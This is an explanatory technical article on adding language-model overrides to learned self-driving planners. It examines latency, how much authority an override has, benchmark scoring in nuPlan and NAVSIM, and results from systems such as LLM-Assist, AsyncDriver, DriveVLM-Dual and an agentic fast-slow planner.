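# Language models as an override on learned driving planners: delay, perception and transparency

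## What is a language-model override on a driving planner?

A language-model override lets a large model, trained mainly on text, change what a self-driving car's ordinary planning software would have done. The ordinary software is a learned planner, a neural network trained on driving data that outputs the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. The planner runs many times a second. The language model is much slower, so the car uses it less often, in many designs only when the scene looks risky or strange. The override is meant to help with long-tail cases, which are driving situations too rare for the training data to cover well.

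A car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) on a two-lane street, and a fallen tree blocks its lane 40 metres ahead. The opposite lane is clear. If the car has only a fast planner, its response depends largely on the perception software that feeds the planner. *DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024) argues that such software detects and tracks familiar objects but omits rare ones. If the tree is missing from the object list, nothing in the planner's input indicates that the car should leave its lane, and the planned path runs through the tree. If the tree is listed as an unnamed obstacle, the planner may produce a sensible detour, or it may stop and stay stopped because most stationary things in its training data were queues of cars that eventually moved.

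Suppose a slow model that accepts camera images runs beside the planner. When the tree comes into view, the model receives an image and takes perhaps a second to answer. Meanwhile, the fast planner keeps issuing paths and the car covers another 10 metres. The answer might be "tree blocks lane, opposite lane clear, slow down and pass on the left", in a form that the planner can use. Whatever the slow model passes to the planner is called the guidance. If a van has come round the bend in the opposite lane since the image was taken, the guidance is stale, because it no longer fits the road. Most designs therefore include a gate, which is a rule or small network that determines when to call the slow model and whether to use its guidance.

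### The fast planner

Some planners receive a summary of the scene. In nuPlan, a dataset and simulator that Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues present in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), this summary contains the tracks of surrounding objects, a detailed map and the state of the traffic lights. Other planners work from raw sensor data. In the *NAVSIM* benchmark (2024), the input is eight camera images, a laser scan, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation goal of left, straight or right.

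In both cases, the output is a list of future positions, usually with headings, which a separate controller turns into steering and acceleration. In the nuPlan simulations in *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the planner outputs a path covering the next eight seconds every tenth of a second, so the car drives only the first tenth of a second of each path before the next one arrives.

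Most learned planners are trained to imitate the paths of human drivers in recordings. They work well in situations close to the recorded ones and less well elsewhere. A small error can move the car slightly off the path a human would take, into a position missing from the recordings, where the next error tends to be larger.

A rule-based planner is not trained this way. The best-known example, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), follows the centre line of the lane and sets its speed by the distance to whatever is ahead. PDM-Closed, which *LLM-Assist* (2024) describes as an extension of IDM, runs several such policies with different settings and keeps the best. *Mosaic* (2026) explains that the planner chooses by simulating each proposal and scoring it for traffic-rule compliance, progress and comfort. Engineers can inspect these rules line by line, but the rules cover only what somebody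 thought to write down. At the fallen tree, plain IDM would stop behind the trunk and wait, because it cannot leave the centre line.

### Models that write

A language model in the strict sense takes in only text, so another program must first describe the road in words. *LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences such as "A vehicle is located 50 meters ahead". A vision-language model also accepts images, so it can work without this description. A vision-language-action model is a single network that turns images and text into a driving path, often after writing out its reasoning (the reasoning trace). The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes these single networks from dual systems, in which a vision-language model reasons or gives guidance and a specialised driving module handles fast, low-level action. A language-model override on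 a driving planner is a dual system.

All of these models are slow because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token needs another pass through the network. Processing a prompt takes less time per token because the network can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. On an in-car chip, Tian and colleagues found that a small model with 1.8 billion parameters took 0.23 seconds to process a prompt of 1,078 tokens and 0.74 seconds to write 59 tokens.

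If the model writes its reasoning before it generates the path, the car has to wait for the whole trace. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the delay as roughly the number of tokens in the trace times the time per token, plus the time to generate the path. *FlashDrive* (2026) profiles one such model, which took 271.7 milliseconds to write its reasoning at 56.4 tokens per second. That is enough time for about 15 tokens, or a short sentence, and it made up 37.9% of the total delay. The whole cycle therefore took about 0.7 seconds, in which the car approaching the tree would travel 7 metres.

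### How much authority the model has

"Override" covers interventions of very different strength. The table orders them by how much of the decision stays with the planner, from most to least.

| Override | What the slow model supplies | At the fallen tree | Effect on the planner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a setting | A number, such as a speed cap | "No faster than 3 m/s" | Influences it |
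| Giving an instruction | A command from a fixed list or in free text | "Pass on the left" | Influences it |
| Feeding in features | Internal numbers with no readable form | A signal that shifts the path leftward | Influences it |
| Choosing among paths | A pick from the planner's own candidates | The candidate that swings widest | Replaces the choice, keeps the paths |
| Replacing the path | A complete path | A detour of the model's own | Replaces it |
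| Braking | A command to stop | A halt short of the trunk | Replaces it |

When a language model supplies settings, instructions or features, the planner still computes the path and can in effect outweigh that input. LanguageMPC, an early system described by Chen and colleagues, used a language model to set a controller's parameters. In AD-H, described by Hamdan, Sima and colleagues in *ETA* (2025), a large model issues commands such as "turn left" and a smaller one works out the waypoints. Chen and colleagues' own system, AsyncDriver, gives the planner features from a language model.

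Choosing among paths is the borderline case. The model decides which path the car drives, but if none of the planner's candidates goes round the tree, the model cannot create one. Replacing the planner's path removes that limit, but also removes the planner's protection against a badly drawn path. *ASSCG* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses replacement, with a gate that selects either the fast branch's path or the slow branch's path; the other has no effect. The design in *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026) first scores the fast path, keeps it if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise calls the vision-language branch. Braking comes last because it cancels any path, though it is also the least expressive override and leaves the car stopped in front of the tree.

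The ordering depends on which component makes the final decision, and the form of the guidance can be misleading about that. The slow model in Tian and colleagues' system only influences the final path, even though it outputs a complete one, because the fast planner uses that path as a starting point for its own. A model with low authority can still have a large effect. For example, a model that only sets a speed cap can stop the car by setting the cap to zero.

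### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test replays a recording of a human driving. The car follows the human's path, and the test compares the planner's proposed path with it. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the planner's path, so each action changes what the car encounters next. The other vehicles may repeat their recorded movements or react to the car. In nuPlan's reactive mode, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), while pedestrians and cyclists still replay the recording.

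The usual open-loop measure is displacement error, the distance in metres between the planner's path and the human's. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean over all points of the path, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at its end. Both can rank a crash above a safe stop. Suppose the human swung 3 metres left to pass the tree at 5 metres per second, returned to the lane, and was 40 metres further on after eight seconds. A path straight through the tree at the same speed is never much more than 3 metres from the human's and ends in the same place. A path that stops safely after 15 metres ends 25 metres from where the human's does. nuPlan's open-loop rules count a path as a miss if it strays more than 16 metres from the human's within the eight seconds, so the safe stop is a miss and the crash is not.

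*NAVSIM* describes further problems with displacement error. For example, "blind" planners that extrapolate the car's past motion and ignore the road still achieve very low errors on the older nuScenes dataset. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), the paper behind PDM-Closed, advises against using open-loop metrics as a main measure of planning. Displacement error alone therefore shows little about how well a planner drives with an override.

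### The nuPlan score and Hard20

The closed-loop nuPlan score for one scenario is a weighted average multiplied by penalty factors:

Score = collision × drivable area × direction × making progress × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

Every term lies between 0 and 1. The progress term compares the distance the car covers along the route with the human driver's. The time-to-collision term is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.95 seconds from hitting something at its current speed and heading, and 0 otherwise. The whole score is multiplied by 0 if the car is at fault in a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, leaves the drivable area, or covers less than about a fifth of the human's distance. An at-fault collision with a single object, such as a traffic cone, halves the score. Papers usually multiply the result by 100, and *CaRL* (2025)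 notes that simulation errors usually prevent a perfect 100.

To see what these rules reward, suppose that in a 15-second test the human driver went round the fallen tree and covered 75 metres, and that nuPlan's labels list the tree as one generic object.

- A car that stops safely after 12 metres has made 16% of the human's progress and scores 0.
- A car that drives through the tree at 5 metres per second loses the time-to-collision term and half of the rest. The simulator moves the car by geometry alone, with no forces of impact, so it carries on down the road and can score 0.34.
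- A car that detours through the opposite lane at 5 metres per second pays the direction penalty, which halves the score of anyone who travels between 2 and 6 metres against the traffic direction within a second. Its best possible score is 0.5. At 7 metres per second it would score 0.

Karnchanachari and colleagues call their scoring an initial, hand-tuned proposal and note that it rewards conservative driving. The scoring suits everyday traffic, but it can penalise the right manoeuvre in the rare cases that motivate overrides.

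Many override papers report the score on Hard20, a set of 279 difficult scenarios that Chen and colleagues assembled. They sampled 100 scenarios of each of the 2023 nuPlan competition's 14 types from the test data, ran the competition's winner, PDM, on them, and kept the 20 of each type on which it scored lowest. The scenarios were thus chosen for being difficult for one rule-based planner, which puts PDM at a disadvantage in any comparison on the set. They are also not necessarily rare. The types include changing lane, starting a left turn and waiting for a pedestrian to cross, and nuPlan excludes heavy rain and night driving.

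Overrides have also been tested on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes it as 220 routes across 44 kinds of interactive scenario, with measures that include a driving score and a success rate.

### The NAVSIM score

NAVSIM sits between the two kinds of test. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second path. A simulated controller then drives that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score, called PDMS after the Predictive Driver Model, resembles nuPlan's:

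PDMS = no collision × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Progress here is relative to what PDM-Closed could safely have achieved, so a stop behind the tree lowers the score only slightly if PDM-Closed would have stopped too. The designers also removed easy scenes, where a car holding its speed and heading would score above 80. On the remaining scenes, that policy scores 22 and the human drivers score 95, which gives a useful scale for judging any planner's results.

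*S2Planner* (2026) points out that PDMS measures one proposed path against a fixed future, not driving over a longer stretch among road users who react. The scene also does not advance while the model computes, so a language model that takes three seconds to override the planner scores the same as one that takes 30 milliseconds, if both propose the same path. PDMS can therefore show whether a slow model's path is good but not whether it would have arrived in time.

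A second version, NAVSIM v2, partly approximates a closed loop. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that after the first path, the planner also faces synthetic follow-up scenes, generated in advance. The scenes nearest to where its first path ended count most. The first-stage score is multiplied by the weighted follow-up score. The extended score (EPDMS) adds penalty factors for traffic lights and driving direction, and includes lane keeping and a second comfort measure in the average. It also waives a penalty wherever the human driver broke the same rule. If the human crossed into the opposite lane to get past the tree, a planner that does the same is not penalised.

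## Why consult a language model in rare and dangerous cases?

The argument for the override has four premises:

1. Planners fail mostly in long-tail cases.
2. Language models carry general knowledge that bears on those cases.
3. The car can recognise such a case early enough to use the model's answer.
4. Calling the model only in those cases keeps the cost low.

If all four hold, a model far too slow to drive could still remove much of the danger the planner leaves. The evidence is stronger for some than for others.

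### Where planners fail

Dangerous situations are rare. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Xu, Lin and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for unusual scenes, such as cyclists losing control, animals on the road and police redirecting traffic. An automatic filter kept 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers reduced that to 0.03%. Training reduces a planner's average error, which such a small share of the data barely affects. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that this rarity, together with the enormous variety of driving environments, is the root cause of the safety problem.

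The premise makes a stronger claim, that most failures happen in these cases. Suppose a planner fails in half of the long-tail cases it meets, and these cases make up 0.03% of its driving. A failure rate of just 1 in 6,700 in ordinary driving would then produce the same number of failures. If the planner's ordinary failure rate is higher than that, the premise is false and its engineers should start with the ordinary failures.

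Research planners can do much worse. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested UniAD, a learned model that drives from camera images, in a simulator that reconstructs real drives and inserts extra cars. UniAD hit a standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while a textbook planner using UniAD's perception hit it in 13. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another learned planner, DiffusionDrive, which had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of the episodes that ended in a collision. Both tests deliberately put a hazard in the car's way, so these rates do not carry over to everyday traffic. Still, avoiding a standing car that the system has already detected does not require general knowledge. The premise is more plausible for a mature commercial system, whose engineers have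 had millions of miles of driving to find and fix such failures.

### What general knowledge adds

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a case that needs a language model, in which a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes past it are clear. A planner that looks only for free space would drive on. Waymo's vision-language model can add a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds the case of a police officer directing traffic by hand, and calls the model's contributions "hints". It also reports that such models are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own. Neither post gives a figure for how much the hints improve driving.

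The fallen tree, by contrast, is mostly a geometry problem. Once the tree is in the object list, the planner has to work out whether the opposite lane has room and whether anyone is coming. If most long-tail cases are like this, a language model adds little.

In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) built interPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenarios, by adding accidents, construction zones, jaywalkers and blocked lanes to nuPlan recordings. PDM-Closed, which scores 92 on ordinary nuPlan scenarios, scored 42 on interPlan. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) extended PDM-Closed without a language model so that it could change lanes, search for a new route at every step and relax some traffic rules when something blocks the road. This version scored 72. Adding a planner built on a language model raised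 the score to 74, a difference equivalent to less than two of the 80 scenarios. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty in current benchmarks is geometric, though they still expect language to help where right of way is ambiguous. InterPlan doesn't include burning vehicles, so this result is weaker evidence about real roads than about the benchmark.

The premise also fails if a model has the relevant knowledge but applies it badly. Hallgarten and colleagues gave language models a text description of the scene once a second and asked them to pick a behaviour from a list, such as "merge left" or "overtake obstacle", which PDM-Closed then carried out. The interPlan score rose from 42 to 53 with Llama-7B and to 48 with the larger Llama-13B, but fell to 40 with GPT-3.5. In the lane-change scenarios, PDM-Closed alone never reached the goal lane and never crashed. With a language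 model, the car reached the goal lane in 43% to 47% of these scenarios but collided in 13% to 23%. The models often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until the car was stuck, and their decisions often contradicted their own analysis of the scene. These early models were far weaker than today's, so the scores are poor evidence of what a current model would choose.

### Recognising the case, and what a call costs

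A planner's mistakes are fairly predictable from information the car already has. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained a small classifier to predict when the learned planner VAD would fail, using only the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path. Given a random failure and a random success, the classifier assigns the failure a higher risk 92.4% of the time. However, the paper defines failure as an average displacement error above 2 metres, so a plan that stops safely where the human drove on can count as a failure.

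Good ranking is also not enough when the cases are this rare. Suppose a gate catches 90% of long-tail cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary moments. In a million moments, 300 of them from long-tail cases, it makes 270 useful calls and almost 50,000 unnecessary ones. Calling the model 5% of the time may be feasible. The bigger problem is that in about 185 of every 186 calls, the scene is an ordinary one that the planner could probably have handled, and the model's answer can only leave the driving unchanged or make it worse. Calling the model rarely also doesn't reduce the hardware cost, since the car must always carry a chip big enough to run the model or stay connected to a model running elsewhere.

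The recognition premise also requires the gate to recognise a hazard early enough for the car to respond, because recognising the fallen tree half a second before impact would be too late to help.

### LLM-Assist: adjusting settings or writing the path

*LLM-Assist*, from 2023, was an early test of the scheme. At each time step, its base planner, PDM-Closed, generates 15 candidate paths by combining three positions (on the lane's centre line, or 1 metre to either side) with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit. It scores them in a short simulation that assumes everyone within 50 metres keeps a constant velocity. If the best score falls below a threshold, the system sends the language model, GPT-3, a text description of the scene along with the candidates' scores.

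In one version of the override, GPT-3 writes a path as a list of coordinates. In the other, it adjusts PDM-Closed's settings, such as the sideways offset, the share of the speed limit to aim for, the gap to the car in front and whether to allow an emergency brake. PDM-Closed then generates new candidates with those settings and scores them in the same simulation. If none reaches the threshold, the system queries GPT-3 again, up to four times per step, and finally takes the highest-scoring candidate.

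The tests covered 1,114 nuPlan scenarios, once with replayed traffic (non-reactive) and once in nuPlan's reactive mode.

| Planner | Non-reactive score | Scenarios failing the collision measure | Reactive score | Scenarios failing the collision measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed alone | 92.51 | 1.95% | 91.79 | 2.09% |
| GPT-3 adjusts settings | 93.05 | 1.69% | 92.20 | 1.82% |
| GPT-3 writes the path | 90.11 | 3.81% | 90.32 | 3.18% |

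In the non-reactive test, collision failures rose from about 22 scenarios to about 42 when GPT-3 wrote the path, but fell by about three when it adjusted settings instead.

The likely reason is that PDM-Closed limits the harm a bad setting can do. The path must still come from PDM-Closed's own car-following rules and score well in the simulation, whereas coordinates written by the model are not constrained by those rules. GPT-3 also drove very poorly when it wrote the path at every step, scoring 18.08 on a sample of 140 scenarios, compared with 94.80 for the version that adjusts settings. The path-writing override's score of 90.11 must therefore depend heavily on the steps at which PDM-Closed drove alone.

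The two versions differ in difficulty as well as authority, because choosing a slower speed is easier than writing coordinates. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a model with poor geometry skills does less damage when a planner turns its advice into a path. It does not show that a model with better spatial skills should have as little authority.

The gain from adjusting settings is small. Raising six of the 1,114 scenarios from 0 to 100 would produce the same 0.54-point increase. The gain also depends on repeated calls. With at most one call per step, the non-reactive score rose by only 0.01 points, to 92.52. In the reactive test, one call per step raised the score by 0.37 points, to 92.16. The score was only 91.85 when GPT-3 had no control over the emergency brake, so most of that gain came from decisions about braking. Changing only GPT-3's temperature, which controls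 how random its answers are, moved the score between 91.91 and 92.24. With GPT-4 in place of GPT-3, the score was 91.11, below that of PDM-Closed alone.

*LLM-Assist* also claims an 11% reduction in "dangerous driving events", a category that includes harsh acceleration and jerk as well as collisions.

One experiment suggests that GPT-3 did not help merely by giving the planner more paths to choose from. When PDM-Closed tried 8,505 combinations of settings at every step, its score dropped to 77.78, probably because the constant-velocity simulation overrated some bad candidates and the planner picked them. None of the experiments compares GPT-3's suggestions with an equally small number of random ones, which would test more directly whether GPT-3's knowledge mattered.

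The evidence on timing is incomplete. The paper shows that PDM-Closed's simulated scores predict fairly well which scenarios will end badly, but it uses the lowest score from any of a scenario's 150 time steps, so a warning just before the crash counts as much as one several seconds earlier. In the timing test, a single request took about 3 seconds with Llama 2, which stood in for GPT-3. Four requests would therefore take about 12 seconds, while each time step lasts a tenth of a second. The paper does not report how often the threshold triggered a call.

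Only some of this carries over to learned planners. A simulation can score a learned planner's path as easily as a rule-based one, so the gate could stay much the same. But a learned planner usually has no setting for following distance, so the model's advice would have to reach it some other way. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, so a suggestion to move over adds an ability it lacks, whereas a learned planner may be able to change lanes but fail to do so in an unfamiliar scene. There is somewhat more room for improvement, however, as Look lists the learned Diffusion Planner at 82.8 on the reactive version of this test. The simulator also gave GPT-3 the exact positions of all objects, which no planner working from cameras can provide.

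### HERMES: language guidance on long-tail data

In *HERMES*, Tang, You and colleagues (2026) tested the knowledge premise more directly, with a learned planner and the rare scenes of WOD-E2E. A vision-language model in the cloud (Qwen3-VL-Flash) receives images from eight cameras, along with the car's recent motion and intended direction. It describes the scene and its hazards, rates the risk as low, medium or high, names a manoeuvre, and gives a short plan with a reason. A text encoder converts this output into two lists of numbers, one for the scene and one for the plan, which the planner combines with its own image and motion features. The planning advice is weighted at 0.3 to keep the planner from relying on it too heavily.

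The main measure is the rater feedback score. For each scene, human experts grade three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. A planner whose path stays close to one of them receives that path's grade, and the score falls towards a minimum of 4 as the path moves away from all three. On the validation set, the planner scored 6.21 without the language annotations and 6.81 with them, a gain of a tenth of the range between 4 and 10. The average displacement error over five seconds fell from 1.94 to 1.82 metres.

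This is better evidence than *LLM-Assist* offers that a language model's description of a rare scene can improve a learned planner's path. But Tang and colleagues computed the annotations in advance, not in the car, and people checked all those for the training and validation sets. The 0.60-point gain therefore comes from human-approved guidance that was available without delay. On the official test set, where nobody could check the annotations, the full system scored 7.39, but there is no result without annotations to compare it with. The test is also open-loop, and every scene received an annotation, so it doesn't show whether a system could recognise a rare case in time or how much time and computing the calls would take.

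Planners without a language model can also do well on these scenes. Xu and colleagues list some at 7.54 to 7.78 on the same leaderboard, above HERMES, although their best entry, at 7.99, uses a language model.

### What an average score hides

An average score over ordinary driving barely reflects long-tail cases. If 0.03% of scenarios are long-tail, a representative set of 1,114 would most likely contain none. Even if 1% were, an override that turned every one of them from a total failure into a perfect drive would raise the average by only one point, and a loss of about one point in each of the other scenarios would cancel the gain.

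Picking out the low scores does not solve the problem. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 scenarios in the same ordinary nuPlan test split, Val14, on which PDM-Closed scored below 60. The simulation was at fault in 20, for example because it started the car off the road. Eight involved unrealistic behaviour by simulated traffic, such as running red lights, and 13 were basic errors such as getting stuck at a stop line. Of the other ten, six were collisions with pedestrians who replayed their recorded movements without reacting to the car, and four were merges with cars that ignored the neighbouring lane. Knowing about the world would have helped in very few of these scenarios.

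A useful test set must deliberately include rare cases, each with a safe solution. interPlan does this with handmade scenarios. It also lifts the penalty for driving in the opposite lane when that is the only way past an obstacle, so the sensible detour round the fallen tree would no longer lose points, and it gives a score of 0 to a car that stays stuck. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adds a fixed set of 80 rare but recoverable scenarios and reports their results separately from the ordinary ones. Scenarios can also be generated in larger numbers. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often on dangerous variants than on the original scenarios. Almost all the extra failures were collisions with an attacking vehicle, so they test reactions more than general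 knowledge. A test set for language models would need more cases that require such knowledge, such as burning vehicles and hand signals.

The number of test scenarios also matters. A planner that completes 80 scenarios without a failure could still have a true failure rate of nearly 4%, at the 95% confidence level.

Counting failures is more informative than averaging scores. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) counts the NAVSIM scenes in which a planner scores zero, and reports 48% fewer of them than for DiffusionDrive. An evaluation of an override should separately count the scenarios that fail only without the language model and those that fail only with it. GPT-3's settings removed three or so collision scenarios in the non-reactive test, which could mean three prevented crashes and no new ones, or twenty prevented and seventeen new, and the average scores could be identical in both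 cases.

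## How does the model's guidance reach the planner, and what can refuse it?

A language model can guide a planner by passing it internal features, a path, an instruction or a constraint. The form determines what a later component can check. A program can test a proposed path for collisions, but it cannot tell whether internal features, which are lists of numbers, are safe to act on. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) separates language used in training, for planning on the road and for explanation afterwards, because each use has different implications for safety and verification. An override uses language for planning on the road, so the model's mistakes reach the steering and brakes unless something refuses them.

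### Features: AsyncDriver

AsyncDriver, from Chen and colleagues, passes features. Its fast planner follows the design of GameFormer, a learned planner built from attention layers, and its language model is Llama2-13B. Each call has four steps:

1. An encoder converts the map and the recent movements of the car and 20 surrounding road users into vectors that Llama can process alongside words.
2. A hand-written program turns the planned route into short text instructions, such as "turn left" with a distance.
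3. Llama processes both inputs but writes no text. The system takes the vector that Llama's final layer computes for the last token (the last hidden state), and a linear layer resizes it to fit the planner.
4. Each decoder layer of the planner mixes this vector, h, into its own features.

The mixing step is called gated cross-attention:

new features = g × softmax(Q·K_hᵀ / √C) · V_h + softmax(Q·K_sᵀ / √C) · V_s

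The second half is the planner's ordinary calculation. Q holds the queries, vectors for the path under construction. K_s and V_s hold a key and a value for each item in the scene, such as a car or a lane. Multiplying a query by a key measures how relevant that item is. Dividing by √C, where C is the length of the vectors, keeps the result in a moderate range, and softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The layer then uses these weights to sum the values. The first half repeats this with a key and value made from h and multiplies the result by g, so the new features are what the planner would have computed alone plus g times the language model's contribution.

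Training starts with g at zero, so the language model has no effect at first. Training then moves g away from zero as far as this reduces the planner's error. The equation does not tie this learned weight to the current scene, so g does not control when the guidance is used, although Chen and colleagues call it an adaptive gate. The equation also contains only one guidance vector, and a softmax over a single item always equals 1. The first half therefore reduces to g × V_h, which is the same for every query. The rest of the network can outweigh this term, but no step checks whether the guidance is right.

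The table below shows the results on Hard20 with reactive traffic. The last two columns are averages of nuPlan's collision and time-to-collision terms, where 100 is best.

| Planner | Score | No at-fault collision | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameFormer | 62.05 | 86.02 | 74.55 |
| PDM-Closed | 64.18 | 87.81 | 73.47 |
| AsyncDriver | 65.00 | 85.13 | 73.48 |
| AsyncDriver with PDM's scorer | 67.48 | 87.63 | 76.70 |

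The language model's features raised GameFormer's score by 2.95 points. Both safety terms fell slightly, but other terms improved, such as staying on the drivable area. PDM's scorer, which uses no language model, added another 2.48 points and more than made up the loss on both safety terms.

About half of the 2.95 points may not depend on a language model. When Chen and colleagues replaced Llama with attention blocks that had no language training, the system still scored 63.27, or 63.59 with a much larger version of the blocks. A simple output layer that computed the path directly from Llama's features scored only 33.91, so the planner is still essential.

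An instruction given to Llama can reach the planner through Llama's features. In one example on an open road, Chen and colleagues replaced the route instruction with "stop", and the car slowed from 10.65 to 1.06 metres per second within six seconds. The decision to stop came from outside Llama, however. Llama also receives the same object tracks as the planner, so a fallen tree missing from the planner's input is missing from Llama's too. The planner can reuse old features between calls to Llama with little loss of score, though this is little evidence of how it would handle sudden hazards.

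### Paths: DriveVLM-Dual

DriveVLM-Dual, from Tian and colleagues, uses a vision-language model to offer the planner a complete path. The model first describes the weather, the road and the objects most likely to affect the car, giving each object a category and a box on the camera image. A conventional 3D detector supplies its own boxes, and the system matches the two sets by category and overlap. The model also receives the measured position, heading and past movement of each matched object, but it has only the image for unmatched ones. If the detector missed a fallen tree, the model would have less accurate geometry for the tree than for matched objects, even though the tree may be the most important object in the scene.

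The model then chooses from 17 basic actions, such as slowing down or changing lanes, and adds what the action relates to and how long it should last. Finally, it writes a list of future positions, W_slow. A neural planner takes this path as an input alongside its own scene features, f:

W_fast = Planner([W_slow, f])

An optimisation-based planner instead uses W_slow as its first guess and improves it step by step. At the fallen tree, stopping and passing on the left may both be good solutions. An optimiser that only makes small improvements tends to end at the one nearest its first guess, so the model's path determines the manoeuvre and the planner works out the details. But if the tree is missing from the planner's object list, nothing in the optimiser's objective penalises driving straight on, and it may remove the detour.

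The original tests were open-loop and used nuScenes. Adding the model's path to the learned planner VAD reduced the average displacement error from 0.37 to 0.31 metres and the collision rate from 0.14% to 0.10%. The combination also did better than the vision-language model alone, which had an error of 0.40 metres and a collision rate of 0.27%. Even a very simple planning network reached 0.31 metres with the model's path. Tian and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the design works with many planners, but it could also be because open-loop tests on nuScenes distinguish poorly between good and bad planners.

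Tian and colleagues also installed the system in a production car, with the planner on one chip and the vision-language model on another. The model took 410 milliseconds on average. The planner can use the model's path "selectively", but the paper gives no rule for when the planner should reject that path.

### Instructions: Agentic Fast-Slow Planning

A short instruction is easier to inspect than a feature vector and leaves the geometry to other software. A different group, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning*, built a system of this kind:

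1. In the car, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters turns the camera image into a graph, which lists each object's type, distance, direction and position in the image.
2. A remote language model, DeepSeek-V3, receives the graph as text. It assesses the obstacles and returns a sequence of instructions, each "left", "right" or "keep", with a driving style that sets the target speed.
3. A search algorithm called A* turns the sequence into a path across a grid of squares 3 metres wide, about the width of a lane.
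4. A controller follows the path, updating the steering and throttle ten times a second.

A* builds a path square by square, always extending the option with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated cost to the goal. This version adds an instruction cost to each step's ordinary geometric cost. Following the current instruction lowers the total, delaying or repeating it raises the total slightly, and contradicting it raises the total much more. In one of the paper's examples, the initial values are −5 for following, 1 for delaying, 0.8 for repeating and 5 for contradicting.

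Suppose the instruction at the fallen tree is "left". Moving left has a geometric cost of 8, and continuing in the lane for one more square has a cost of 5. Adding the instruction costs changes the totals to 3 for left and 6 for continuing, so the path moves left. If a parked van raises the geometric cost of moving left to 12, the total for left becomes 7, and the path continues in the lane for now. The geometry can therefore delay the language model's instruction but not cancel it, because the paper counts a path as valid only if it has completed every instruction by the time it reaches the goal.

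The controller has more power to refuse. It must keep a minimum distance from every obstacle, even if the path goes closer, and it can follow a locally computed path instead of the remote one.

Chen, Wang and colleagues timed the decision step on 48 scenes. DeepSeek-V3 took 4.13 seconds on average with the graph, while a vision-language model working directly from the image took 10.24 seconds. The graph may not account for the whole difference, since the models were different too. The two models' decisions had an average match score of 0.73 out of 1, which measures their agreement, not whether either was right. Even 4.13 seconds is too long for a sudden hazard, because at 10 metres per second the car would cover 41 metres in that time and hit the tree.

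The driving test took place in CARLA at a target speed of only 4.2 metres per second, on a course of about 85 metres with seven obstacles. On an accurate map, the full system finished in 14.9 seconds, compared with 17.0 for the controller alone and 17.3 for the controller with ordinary A*. Its largest sideways deviation was 3.7 metres, compared with 6.3 for the controller alone and 6.2 with ordinary A*. Results were similar on two deliberately shifted maps, although ordinary A* had a slightly smaller average deviation on one of them. Chen, Wang and colleagues repeated each test ten times but report only the successful runs, so the results show smoother and faster driving but not whether the instructions make a crash less likely.

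### Constraints on a controller

The controllers in these systems use model predictive control (MPC). Many times a second, the controller computes the steering and acceleration that minimise a cost function over the next few time steps without breaking any constraint. It applies the first step, then repeats the computation.

*Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) lets a language model set one of the constraints on a model predictive controller (MPC). The MPC rewards distance covered and penalises abrupt changes in control. Its plans must obey the car's physics, keep the car on the road and keep it a minimum distance from other cars in its lane. Because their future positions are uncertain, the minimum distance applies to both ends of the range where each car might be.

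If the MPC also has to choose the lane, it must solve for a discrete choice together with continuous steering and acceleration, and this problem often has no solution. Wang and colleagues give the lane choice to GPT-4, which receives a text description of the traffic and picks the left, middle or right lane. The MPC treats the answer as a constraint for five control steps. If no combination of steering and acceleration satisfies all the constraints, the system rejects the lane and asks GPT-4 to choose again. GPT-4 never sets the minimum distance to other cars, so a bad choice of lane is refused as long as the predictions of the other cars' movements are right.

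If no lane works, the car stays where it is and brakes at

(own speed² − speed of the car ahead²) / (2 × (gap − safety margin)).

If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind another travelling at 10 metres per second, and the margin is 5 metres, this is 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking.

In five simulated motorway drives, this system had no collisions, while an earlier language-model driver crashed in four of its five. With so few drives, the true crash rate could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The average delay was 1.7 seconds, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for real driving.

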